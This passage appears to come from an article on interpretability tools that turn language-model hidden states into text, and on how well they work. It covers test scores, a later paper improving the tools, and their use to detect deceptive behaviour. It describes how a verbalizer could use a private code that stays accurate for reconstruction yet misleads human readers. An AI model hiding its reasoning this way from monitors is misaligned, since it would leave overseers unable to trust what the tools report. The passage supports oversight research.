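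An activation oracle's output did little better, at 19%, but the researcher gave it only a general request. A specific question, such as where the car is, would be a fairer test.

A description can be false even when the hidden state is reconstructed accurately from it. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "garage" for a driveway and "driveway" for a garage, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstruction would be as accurate as before, but a person reading the description would misunderstand where the car was. Denamganaï proves a general version of this. In practice, such private codes didn't explain the low scores, because another reconstructor that had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer did just as well.

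Mossing, who worked on the original autoencoder, and Bazzani have tried to fix some of these problems. Their November paper, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes versions that use hidden states from several layers and tokens and make fewer false claims. The new versions did better on tests that included identifying whether a hint had misled a model, which is close to the task the autoencoders failed in the two audits. Every test score improved early in training, but some later got worse.

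Apart from the V-lens stories and Jo's activation oracle, no study appears to have used these tools on physical scenes with varied wording. Researchers have so far used them mainly to look for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic needs such tools more urgently because its models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and writes that the tools need improving and evaluating as well as deploying.
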